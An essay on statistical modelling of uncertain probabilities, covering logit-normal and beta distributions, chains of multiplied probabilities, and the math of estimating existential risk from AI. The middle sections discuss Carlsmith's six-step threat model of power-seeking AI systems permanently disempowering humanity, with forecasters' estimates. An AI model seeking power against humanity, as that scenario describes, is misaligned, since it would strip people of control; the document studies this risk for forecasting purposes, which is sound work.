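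The approximation fails when the layers are weak. If the chance of getting through each of three layers is 90%, the chance of getting through all three is 73%. The logarithms of the three probabilities add up to −0.32, but the log-odds of getting through all three are +0.99.

Howes was unsure whether any of this was useful. He wanted a scale on which every step down in probability deserved the same spending, and log-odds do not provide one. In his example, p is the yearly probability of extinction, and an intervention halves it permanently. Halving it from 50% to 25% adds two years to humanity's expected survival, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds 100 years. Yet the first change is larger in log-odds (1.10 compared with 0.70). A difference in log-odds measures the strength of the evidence needed to move between two probabilities, not the value of reducing the risk, which also depends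 on the stakes.

### The logit-normal distribution

A probability p has a *logit-normal distribution* if its log-odds are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To draw a value of p, the computer draws x from that normal distribution and converts it to 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Quantiles are equally easy to calculate, because converting log-odds to probabilities preserves their order. The median of the log-odds is μ, so the median probability is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so converting μ + 1.645σ gives the 95th percentile of p.

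The density at p is

1/(σ√(2π) p(1 − p)) × exp(−(ln(p/(1 − p)) − μ)²/(2σ²))

The exponential term is the usual bell curve, evaluated at the log-odds of p. The factor p(1 − p) in the denominator corrects for the change of scale. An interval 0.1 percentage points wide covers about 0.1 on the log-odds scale near 1%, but only 0.004 near 50%.

The mean of a logit-normal distribution has no closed-form formula, so the modeller has to calculate it numerically. Converting μ, the mean of the log-odds, back to a probability gives the median, which differs from the mean unless μ is zero.

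The statistician N. L. Johnson described the family in 1949. SAS's *The Johnson SB distribution* (2020) lists the four distributions in his system: the normal, the lognormal, a bounded one called SB and an unbounded one called SU. The logit-normal is the SB distribution with limits at 0 and 1. The full SB distribution has four parameters and adjustable limits, so a modeller can stretch it between an expert's minimum and maximum, as PERT stretches the beta.

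Frederic and Lad, in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*, complain that the uninformative name SB has kept many practising statisticians from noticing the family. The lack of a formula for the mean probably contributed too. The mean has to be calculated numerically, which Johnson described in 1949 as "straightforward though tedious".

Mead published a generalised version in 1965, which Svetunkov cites as the reference for his R functions for the distribution. Aitchison and Shen (1980), in *Logistic-Normal Distributions*, extended the idea to several shares that add up to 1, such as the proportions of different minerals in a rock. Statisticians had mostly used these distributions as a substitute for the Dirichlet, the beta's counterpart for several shares, but Aitchison and Shen wanted to use them to describe data directly. Their name for the family, logistic-normal, is still common.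 It is easily confused with the logistic distribution, which *Log-normal and logistic-normal terminology* points out is completely different.

### Fitting the attack step

Two percentiles are enough to fit a logit-normal distribution by hand. For the attack step, let 1% be the 5th percentile and 30% the 95th. Their log-odds are −4.595 and −0.847. The midpoint between them is μ, and the distance between them is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations:

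μ = (−4.595 − 0.847)/2 = −2.72

σ = (−0.847 + 4.595)/3.29 = 1.14

The median is 6.2%. The chance of exceeding 25% is 7.7%, and the chance of exceeding 50% is 0.8%.

The fit doesn't use the expert's most likely value of 5%. That value is 4 percentage points above the lowest figure and 25 below the highest, but on the log-odds scale the distances are 1.65 and 2.10. The log-odds scale therefore removes most of the lopsidedness that caused trouble for the triangular and PERT distributions. If the expert's "most likely" value was a median, 5% is close to the fitted median of 6.2%. If it was the peak of the density, the fit is poorer, because the fitted curve peaks at 1.9% when plotted against probability.

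A short sum over μ and the points whole numbers of standard deviations on either side of it gives the mean. Each term is the point converted from log-odds to a probability, multiplied by the height of the standard bell curve at that number of standard deviations.

| Standard deviations from μ | Weight | Probability | Contribution to the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
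| −2 | 5.4% | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 24.2% | 2.1% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 39.9% | 6.2% | 2.46 |
| 1 | 24.2% | 17.1% | 4.13 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 39.1% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 66.7% | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 9.5%, and a finer grid gives the same figure. More than two-thirds of it comes from the last three rows, so the mean depends heavily on the expert's upper limit.

Whether 6.2% or 9.5% is the better single estimate depends on how it will be used. Mateu-Figueras, Pawlowsky-Glahn and Egozcue (2008), in *The normal distribution in some constrained sample spaces*, argue that when subtraction is not the natural way to compare two percentages, it is more convenient to do the whole analysis in a different geometry. In log-odds, the centre of this distribution is μ, which corresponds to 6.2% and is a sensible summary of what the expert believes about the step. But expected losses are proportional to the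 probability itself, so anyone calculating the expected damage from an attack needs 9.5%.

The expert's figures may also be distorted in a systematic way. In the experiment described in *Dissecting Bayes*, people looked at a sample of points and estimated the probability that further points would fall within marked intervals. They consistently overestimated the probabilities of small and medium intervals. Zhang and Maloney model such errors as a straight line in log-odds:

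judged log-odds = γ × true log-odds + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p₀

Here p₀ is a probability that people judge correctly, and a γ below 1 pulls all other judgments towards it. With γ = 0.7 and p₀ = 50%, someone would estimate a true probability of 1% as 3.9%.

A modeller who knew γ and p₀ could reverse the error, and the corrected distribution would still be logit-normal. With those same two values, the correction would move the 90% range for the attack step from 1–30% to about 0.1–23%, and the median from 6.2% to 2.0%. But nobody has measured γ for this expert, and a value taken from judgments about dots on a screen may not apply to judgments about hackers.

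### Beta and logit-normal near the ends

Beta(1.21, 9.41) has the same 5th and 95th percentiles, so the two distributions can be compared on equal terms.

| Attack step | Beta | Logit-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Mean | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Chance of a value above 25% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| Chance of a value above 50% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a value above 75% | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| Chance of a value below 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
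| Chance of a value below 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0000006% |

Above 30%, the logit-normal has the heavier tail. Below 1%, the beta does, and the gap there soon becomes enormous.

For small p, the beta's probability of a value below p is approximately p^α/(α B(α, β)). Each time p is divided by 10, that probability is divided by 10^α, which is about 16 for this curve. The logit-normal's probability falls roughly like exp(−(ln p − μ)²/(2σ²)). Because of the square in the exponent, each division of p by 10 reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. Going from 1% to 0.1% divides it by about 400, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% divides it by nearly 20,000. As p approaches zero, the probability falls faster than any power of p.

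Frederic and Lad note in *A Technical Note on the Logitnormal Distribution* that some beta and logit-normal distributions resemble each other, but that the two families differ most near 0 and 1. A logit-normal density always falls to zero at both ends, so it cannot reproduce the beta's J and U shapes.

The difference grows as α shrinks. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%, but a third of its probability lies below one in a million. A modeller who chose it only for its mean and wide spread would also be implying that the event is quite likely to be practically impossible.

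This hardly affects an average risk, because values near zero add almost nothing to a mean. It matters a great deal if a regulator asks how likely the risk is to be below one in a million. It also matters when the model divides by p. For example, an attacker who succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. The mean of 1/p over the beta distribution is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. For the attack step, it is 46 attempts. Over the logit-normal, the mean is 1 + e^(−μ + σ²/2), which is always finite and is 30 for the same step.

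The beta and logit-normal also respond differently to a long run of failures. After 20 consecutive failures, the mean is 4.0% for the beta and 3.5% for the logit-normal. After 1,000, it is 0.12% for the beta and 0.26% for the logit-normal, because the logit-normal prior gave so little probability to very small values. Updating the logit-normal requires numerical integration, unlike updating the beta.

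The logit-normal makes it easy to link several inputs. The modeller draws their log-odds from a joint normal distribution with whatever correlation seems right, then converts each one to a probability. The conversion changes the correlation only slightly. Frederic and Lad calculated that for two probabilities with means of 60%, a correlation of 0.5 between the log-odds becomes 0.49 between the probabilities when σ is 1, and 0.46 when σ is 2.5.

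### Failure probabilities in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long had to describe very small probabilities. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the NRC, covers how to estimate the inputs to reactor risk models. Analysts in this field often use a lognormal distribution for the probability that a component fails, and specify it by its median and an *error factor*, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median.

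A lognormal distribution works well for reliable equipment. If a pump's probability of failing to start has a median of 0.1% and an error factor of 10, fewer than one draw in a million exceeds 100%. It works less well for human error under pressure, where with a median of 10% and an error factor of 5, about 0.9% of draws exceed 100%. For the attack step, a lognormal distribution with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1% and 30% exceeds 100% about once in 400 draws.

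Discarding or capping those draws would distort the estimate, as it does with a normal distribution. It is better to assume that the logarithm of the odds, rather than the logarithm of the probability, is normally distributed, which makes the probability logit-normal. This changes almost nothing for the pump, because at a probability of 0.1% the odds are only 0.1% larger than the probability. For the human error, a logit-normal distribution keeps the median at 10% and the 95th percentile at 50% and never exceeds 100%. However, the analyst can no longer use the convenient fact that the product of independent lognormal variables is also lognormal.

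### When σ is large

Frederic and Lad warn that a huge σ often expresses a strong belief that the probability is close to 0 or 1, even if the modeller chose it because they know very little about the probability. With μ = 0 and σ = 10, about 65% of the distribution lies below 1% or above 99%, and only 17% lies between 10% and 90%. A σ of about 1.7 gives a distribution much closer to uniform.

Howes met the same problem in his research on HIV. He was fairly sure that the share of people with the virus in a region was not close to 0% or 100%, so he had to avoid putting much probability on log-odds outside −5 to 5 (0.7% to 99.3%). He recommends simulating from the chosen distributions before using any data, to check that they match what the modeller believes.

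A large σ can also give the density two peaks. The peaks, and any dip between them, lie where

ln(p/(1 − p)) = σ²(2p − 1) + μ

The left side is a curve whose slope, 1/(p(1 − p)), is at least 4. The right side is a straight line with slope 2σ². The line can cross the curve three times only if it is steeper than the curve somewhere, so the distribution can have two peaks only if σ² is above 2.

That condition is necessary but not always sufficient. With σ = 2, the density has two peaks only if the median is between about 26% and 74%. The attack step has a σ² of 1.30, so it has a single peak. To have two peaks with the same median, it would need a σ of about 2.5, and its 90% range would then run from 0.1% to 80%.

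### Exact zeros and ones

The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so a logit-normal distribution gives no probability to either. This is usually reasonable for an uncertain probability, but if none of 40 recorded attempts succeeded, the observed success rate has no finite log-odds to average or plot. Analysts sometimes add half a success and half a failure, which gives log-odds of ln(0.5/40.5), or −4.39. It is sounder to keep the counts and calculate how likely they are for each possible value of p.

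A step may be impossible, for example because the company has already removed the software that the attack needs. The modeller can then assign some probability to p = 0 and use the logit-normal for the rest. If the modeller gives the attack step a 10% chance of being impossible, 20 failures in a row raise that probability to 25%. This is because the chance of seeing those failures is 100% if the step is impossible, but about 33%, averaged over the logit-normal distribution, if it is possible. A single success would reduce the probability that the step is impossible to zero.

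## What happens when uncertain probabilities are multiplied in a chain?

Suppose a harm occurs only if six steps all happen, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the six probabilities are independent, the average probability of the harm is the product of their averages, 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. But the median is 0.07%, because most combinations of high and low values give a product far below the average.

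| Steps at 90% | Chance of this combination | Probability of the whole chain | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.0009% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.008% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 0.83 |

More than half of the average comes from the last row, which has a chance of only 1 in 64. High and low values don't cancel out in a product as they do in a sum. Lowering a step from 50% to 10% divides the product by 5, while raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies the product by only 1.8.

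Now suppose the six probabilities are either all high or all low. Half the time the chain has a probability of 53%, and the other half one in a million, so the average is 27%. Each step still averages 50%, and only the correlation between the steps has changed.

The rule for two uncertain quantities is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E means the average. The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when x and y tend to be high together. For two steps that are both at 10% or both at 90%, it is 0.16, so the average product is 0.25 + 0.16, or 41%. If one step is always high when the other is low, the covariance is −0.16 and the average product is 9%. Medians have no such simple rule.

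### Updating on the earlier steps

A forecaster can reach the 27% without distributions by asking how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. The first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the forecaster should be 90% sure that all the probabilities are high, so the probability of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The same reasoning gives 89% for the third step and about 90% for each of the last three. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 27%.

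A forecaster who forgets to update would give each of the six steps 50% and get 1.6% for the whole chain. Single numbers can therefore take full account of correlation, but only if the forecaster imagines that each earlier step has happened and considers what else would then be likely.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

The chain at the centre of the debate about AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In it, Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems permanently take power from humanity and so destroy most of its long-term potential. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to estimate the same six probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential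 risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their median estimates with Carlsmith's own.

| Step, if all the earlier ones happen | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
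| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that a chain like this can mislead, because people may not update enough on the earlier steps, and every extra step lowers the result if they are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. For example, scientists might build such systems out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He therefore treated the product as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

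As a partial check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but the two estimates were not independent because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

His low and high values for the steps gave overall probabilities of about 1% and 40%. When he sampled the steps' probabilities from distributions instead, the range narrowed, as it did in the bowtie model of losing control of AI. He noted that the sampling missed some of the correlations.

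The superforecasters also directly estimated the probability of the whole chain. Their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the steps. This gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. The forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median of the products is 18%.

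### "Dissolving" AI risk

In 2022, the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe once people had invented human-level AI, and it described an estimate below 3% as a major change. Froolow (2022), writing under a pseudonym, estimated 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

The essay adapted Carlsmith's chain to the Future Fund's question. It took the invention of advanced AI as given and added a step to exclude disasters that people had deliberately told an AI to cause. Froolow then asked readers of three online forums about each step. Of the 42 people who replied, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

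To turn the replies into a distribution, the simulation picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions, making a fresh pick each time, and multiplied their answers. It repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why nobody has detected alien civilisations.

Just over half of the runs gave a probability below 3%, while about 5% of them gave 50% or more. Froolow concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and that forecasters had overestimated it because they expected low and high values to cancel out.

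The 1.6% figure is the *geometric mean of the odds*, calculated by averaging the log-odds of all the runs and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) of the same runs was about 9.7%.

| Calculation from the survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
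| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 runs | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of the odds over the 5,000 runs | 1.6% |

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from two changes in the type of average, although the essay presented it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. Changing the average used for each step lowers the result from 18.7% to 9.7%, and changing the average used for the final result lowers it to 1.6%. With arithmetic means throughout, the simulation made no difference, as expected from the rule for products when the simulation draws every step independently.

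However, drawing the answers independently also affected the result. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging the products instead gives an arithmetic mean of about 17%. Missing answers may explain part of the difference. The rest reflects the correlation between each person's answers, which independent draws lose. SaferAI's method preserves this correlation by using one expert for a whole run.

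The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few very low answers. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one step a probability below 10%. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of the odds rose to about 7%. He had already changed answers of 0% to 1%, because a single zero would have made the geometric mean zero.

### Which average makes a fair bet?

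Other readers of the essay objected that 1.6% could not be the fair betting odds implied by the simulation. One gave an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. A player wins only if both land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. Suppose the player receives $80 for a win and pays $20 for a loss. At 25%, the bet gains $5 on average. At 9%, it appears to lose $11 on average. If many people played the game, each with a new second coin, about a quarter would win, so the player should use the arithmetic mean and accept the bet.

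The geometric mean of the odds does make sense for combining several forecasters' estimates of the same event. It treats 99.99% as a much stronger claim than 99%, while an arithmetic mean hardly distinguishes them. It also gives the same result whether the forecasters all update on a new fact before or after averaging their log-odds.

However, each run of a simulation is a case that the modeller considers possible, with a known share of the probability, rather than a rival forecast. The overall chance of an event is therefore the arithmetic mean of its chances in those cases. A modeller could reasonably combine the 42 answers to each question with the geometric mean of the odds, but once the answers become a distribution to sample from, only the arithmetic mean across the runs gives the probability of the catastrophe.

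Froolow replied that either average was defensible but still slightly preferred the geometric mean. The essay's main point was that no summary figure can replace the whole distribution. Froolow wanted funders to prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, and to spend more on finding out which one we live in. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure, but it assumes that the distribution describes real differences between possible worlds and not just differences between survey respondents.

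### Widening the distributions

In 2023, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* examined the same effect with an interactive model built in the simulation program Analytica. Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for the six steps. For each step, the model fits a logit-normal distribution with the same variance in log-odds as the reviewers' answers. The user chooses whose estimate is the median.

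With the reviewers' median answers, half of the distribution for the whole chain lies below 1% and about a tenth lies above 15%. The article interprets this distribution as the chance that an expert would give a particular estimate, but it also reports that the reviewers' own answers imply a median of 9.15%. The model draws each step's probability independently, so most of its imaginary experts combine one reviewer's optimism about the third step with another's about the fifth.

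Another calculation starts from Carlsmith's single numbers and gradually widens all six distributions by the same amount. The median for the chain falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean decreases only very slightly. The table below repeats the calculation for two values of σ, the standard deviation of each step's log-odds, and adds the case in which all six steps rise and fall together.

| σ for each step | Median, independent | Mean, independent | Median, together | Mean, together |
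|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 12% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 21% |

When the steps move together, the median doesn't fall, because the middle run has every step at its own median, but the mean rises to about four times its original value. So the same uncertainty about each step can make the risk look much smaller or much larger, depending on the correlation and on which average the modeller reports.

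The last column shows how far off Carlsmith could be if he hadn't updated his answers at all to account for the earlier steps. If he had fully updated each one, his six numbers would already include the correlation and their product would be right, so the column doesn't show that he should have said 21%.

### Holding the median or the mean fixed

The mean for independent steps falls a little in the table because each step's median stays fixed as its distribution widens. A median of 80% leaves more room below it than above it, so the mean of a logit-normal distribution with that median drops to 70% at σ = 2. For a step with a median of 40%, the mean rises to 44%. Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above 50%, so the falls outweigh the rises.

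If the modeller holds the means fixed instead, the mean for the chain stays at exactly 5.1%, however wide the distributions are. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes this and reports that the choice made no visible difference to its main graph.

The choice can matter far more for rare events. A logit-normal distribution with a median of 1% and a σ of 2 has a mean of 4.4%. In a chain of two such steps, holding the medians at 1% would raise the average from 0.01% to about 0.19%, a factor of 19. The chain's median would hardly change, because a logit-normal distribution is almost lognormal near zero, and the median of a product of independent lognormals is the product of their medians. The article's claim that the median falls whatever the shape of the distributions is therefore too strong.

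Whether to treat the expert's number as a mean or a median depends on what the expert meant by it. If it is the probability at which they would bet on the step, it is already an average over everything they consider possible, so the modeller should use it as the mean. If the expert was describing the middle of a range, it is a median.

### Why the method worked for alien civilisations

Multiplying best guesses for the number of stars, the chance of life on a planet and so on suggests that our galaxy should contain many detectable civilisations, yet nobody has found one. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the best guesses with wide distributions and drew from each independently. The average number of civilisations remained large, but the chance that there were no others became large too.

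Froolow quotes a simplified version by the writer Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion civilisations if it lands heads and none besides ours if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains why this reasoning doesn't carry over to AI risk. The question about aliens concerns the probability that a number is below one. That probability depends on the lower part of the number's distribution, and uncertainty about the factors can greatly increase it. Carlsmith's question concerns the probability of a catastrophe, which is the mean of the distribution. If a fair coin toss decided whether our world had no risk or a 10% risk, we would face a 5% risk.

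### When survival requires everything to go right

Uncertainty raises the median risk, rather than lowering it, if a catastrophe is the default and humanity must succeed at several tasks to avoid it. Suppose six safeguards must all work, and the probability that each one works is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The calculation at the start of this section now gives the chance of survival, which has a median of 0.07%. The median risk is therefore 99.93%, compared with 98.4% if each safeguard has a known probability of 50%. The mean risk is 98.4% in both cases.

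Turning Carlsmith's statements into negative ones would not be enough to produce this reversal, although *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests it would. Carlsmith gives a version of his argument in which any one of six pieces of good news prevents the catastrophe, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, which are 100% minus his original numbers. A logit-normal distribution stays logit-normal when p becomes 1 − p, so the simulation would give exactly the same distribution of risk. The reversal requires a different model of the world, in which survival depends on several separate successes.

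Researchers disagree about which model fits AI. Nate Soares, who considers a catastrophe very likely, lists many things that all have to go right. He thinks many groups will be able to build dangerous systems, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. In his view, preventing this would require someone to build a safe system first and quickly use it to remove the danger. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier threats by responding to problems as they appeared, without meeting a fixed list of conditions. A model that requires every condition to hold leaves out this possibility.

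A modeller who is unsure whether to use a chain like Carlsmith's or a model of required successes can give some weight to both. If the chain gives 5% and the model of required successes gives 80%, even a one-in-five weight on the second raises the overall estimate to 20%. No choice of distribution for the steps of Carlsmith's chain would have revealed this, because the uncertainty is about which steps matter and how they fit together.

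### What a distribution over a probability can mean

So far, second-order distributions have described at least three things: the spread of opinion, how much new evidence might change a belief, and variation between possible worlds.

The distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers describes how much those reviewers disagree. The average of their answers is a good estimate only if each reviewer deserves equal weight. A different group of reviewers could give very different answers.

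The second meaning concerns one person's future beliefs. In a footnote, Carlsmith contrasts being 50% confident that one's confidence is above 90% with being 50% confident that it would be above 90% after six months of thought. The second makes much more sense, but it comes with a constraint. If someone's estimate is 5% today, their possible estimates after more research must average 5%, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise they should change their estimate now. They can still think the estimate will probably fall. For example, they might see a 90% chance that it will fall to 1%, as long as they also see a 10% chance that it will rise to 41%.

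In the third meaning, the probability itself differs from case to case. Houses with different wiring, for example, have different risks of fire, whatever anyone believes about them. Froolow used such a house to show why the distribution matters. An estate agent says that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, while the rest have a 1% chance. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses.

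Someone insuring a single house for one year needs to know only the 10% risk, but other decisions depend on the whole distribution. If every house had a 10% risk, the chance of getting through five years without a fire would be 59%. With the two kinds of wiring, it is 78%, because most houses have a low risk every year. A fire would also be much more informative, raising the chance that Smith did the wiring from 18% to 92% and the estimated risk for the following year from 10% to 46%.

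The distribution also determines how much more information is worth. Suppose a fire costs $300,000, and rewiring costs $20,000 and reduces the risk to 1%. Over one year, doing nothing costs $30,000 on average, and rewiring immediately costs $23,000, including the remaining risk. If the owner first finds out who did the wiring and rewires only if it was Smith, the average cost is about $6,700. The information is therefore worth up to about $16,300 to the owner, but it would be worth nothing if every house had a 10% risk.

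Variation can also reduce the value of an intervention. A safety measure that halves the odds of a catastrophe lowers a 50% risk by 17 points, to 33%. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the mean is still 50%, but the same measure lowers it by only 0.7 points on average, because it helps most when the outcome is in doubt. This assumes that the measure can't turn a 99% world into a 1% world, and a survey of probabilities doesn't show which differences between the worlds people can change. If the worlds differ in whether careful or careless companies build the first powerful systems, a policy that affects who builds them could be extremely valuable.

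### Describing uncertainty without probabilities

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability is often the wrong tool for such questions. P(doom) is the informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance. He thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk and that a single probability hides it.

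In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. You can be sure of one star in six, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you assume the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it closes once you have seen every side.

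Lohn proposes describing an expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). He converts them to a probability with the formula C/(C + N). Very different views can give the same result:

| C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

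The first expert has strong evidence, mostly against a catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way. The conversion can also make similar views look very different. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.05%, if they differed enough in their evidence against it and in their ignorance. Nobody asked the groups about their Belief or ignorance, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction.

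Lohn objects to second-order distributions mainly because they impose a structure that evidence rarely justifies, such as a flat or normal shape. In the die example, the possible chances of rolling a star are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6, so Belief and Plausibility are the ends of the support. To get a distribution, the modeller must also say how likely each of these chances is. One common approach treats every share of stars as equally likely at first, then updates on the three visible sides. It gives a 37% chance of rolling a star, not 33%, but neither number follows from what you have seen.

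But someone who has to bet on the die needs a single probability between 17% and 67%, and Belief and Plausibility don't supply one. The ratio between the two also becomes enormous in a chain. If each of six steps has a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 90%, and the evidence for each step is separate, the whole chain has a Belief of one in a million and a Plausibility of 53%. Those limits accurately reflect how little is known, but almost any policy would be consistent with them.

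Combining experts' views requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

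These rules assume that each expert brings new evidence. If both have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for a yes-or-no event without ignorance means taking the geometric mean of the odds. In the example, this gives 17%, about four times the answer from Dempster's rule. Whether the analyst thinks the experts share evidence therefore matters as much here as it does in a chain of probabilities.

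Lohn acknowledges that the rules can disagree and sometimes produce paradoxical results. He also accepts that experts may judge Belief and Plausibility less accurately, since they have had more practice with probabilities, but his main aim is clearer communication. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

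## How should the fraction of AI research that is automated be modelled?

If automated tasks take no time, automating a fraction f of AI research makes it 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The speed-up is 2 when f is 50%, 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%, and it grows without limit as f approaches 100%. Raising f from 95% to 99% therefore makes the speed-up five times as large, whereas the same change to one step in a chain of probabilities increases the result by only about 4%.

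The formula is a case of Amdahl's law from computer engineering, under which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. When f is low, the choice of distribution hardly affects the average speed-up. For example, Kwa's range for January 2026, 25 to 50%, gives an average of 1.62 with a flat distribution and 1.61 with a triangular one that peaks in the middle. But when f can approach 100%, the choice can determine whether the average is finite.

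### The average speed-up under each family

If f is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the average speed-up is infinite. The speed-up exceeds s when f exceeds 1 − 1/s, which has probability 1/s, so a tenth of draws give a speed-up above 10 and a hundredth give one above 100. Speed-ups between 1 and 10 contribute ln 10, or about 2.3, to the average. Each later tenfold band, starting with 10 to 100, contributes the same amount, and there are infinitely many bands.

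A simulation can hide this, because the average of any finite number of runs is finite. The average is typically about 9 after 1,000 runs and about 16 after a million, and it does not converge as more runs are added.

For a beta distribution, multiplying the density by 1/(1 − f) lowers the exponent of (1 − f) by one. The average speed-up is therefore a ratio of two beta functions:

B(α, β − 1)/B(α, β) = (α + β − 1)/(β − 1)

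This holds only if β is greater than 1. Otherwise the average is infinite, as it is for the uniform distribution, which is Beta(1, 1).

The logit-normal distribution, which makes the log-odds of f normal, always gives a finite average. The speed-up minus one equals the odds of f:

1/(1 − f) − 1 = f/(1 − f)

If the log-odds are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds are lognormal, and their mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). The average speed-up is therefore 1 + exp(μ + σ²/2).

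Triangular and PERT distributions cap the speed-up if their maximum, b, is below 1. If b is exactly 1, the average speed-up is still finite under both, provided that the most likely value, m, is below 1. For PERT, the average is 1.25/(1 − m), a quarter more than the speed-up at m, whatever the minimum, a. For the triangular distribution, it is 2 ln((1 − a)/(1 − m))/(m − a).

| Distribution of f | Centre | Average speed-up |
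|---|---|---|
| Triangular from 0 to 100% | Most likely value 90% | 5.1 |
| PERT from 0 to 100% | Most likely value 90% | 12.5 |
| Beta(90, 10) | Mean 90% | 11 |
| Beta(18, 2) | Mean 90% | 19 |
| Beta(9, 1) | Mean 90% | Infinite |
| Logit-normal, σ = 1 | Median 90% | 16 |
| Logit-normal, σ = 2 | Median 90% | 68 |
| Logit-normal, σ = 3 | Median 90% | 811 |

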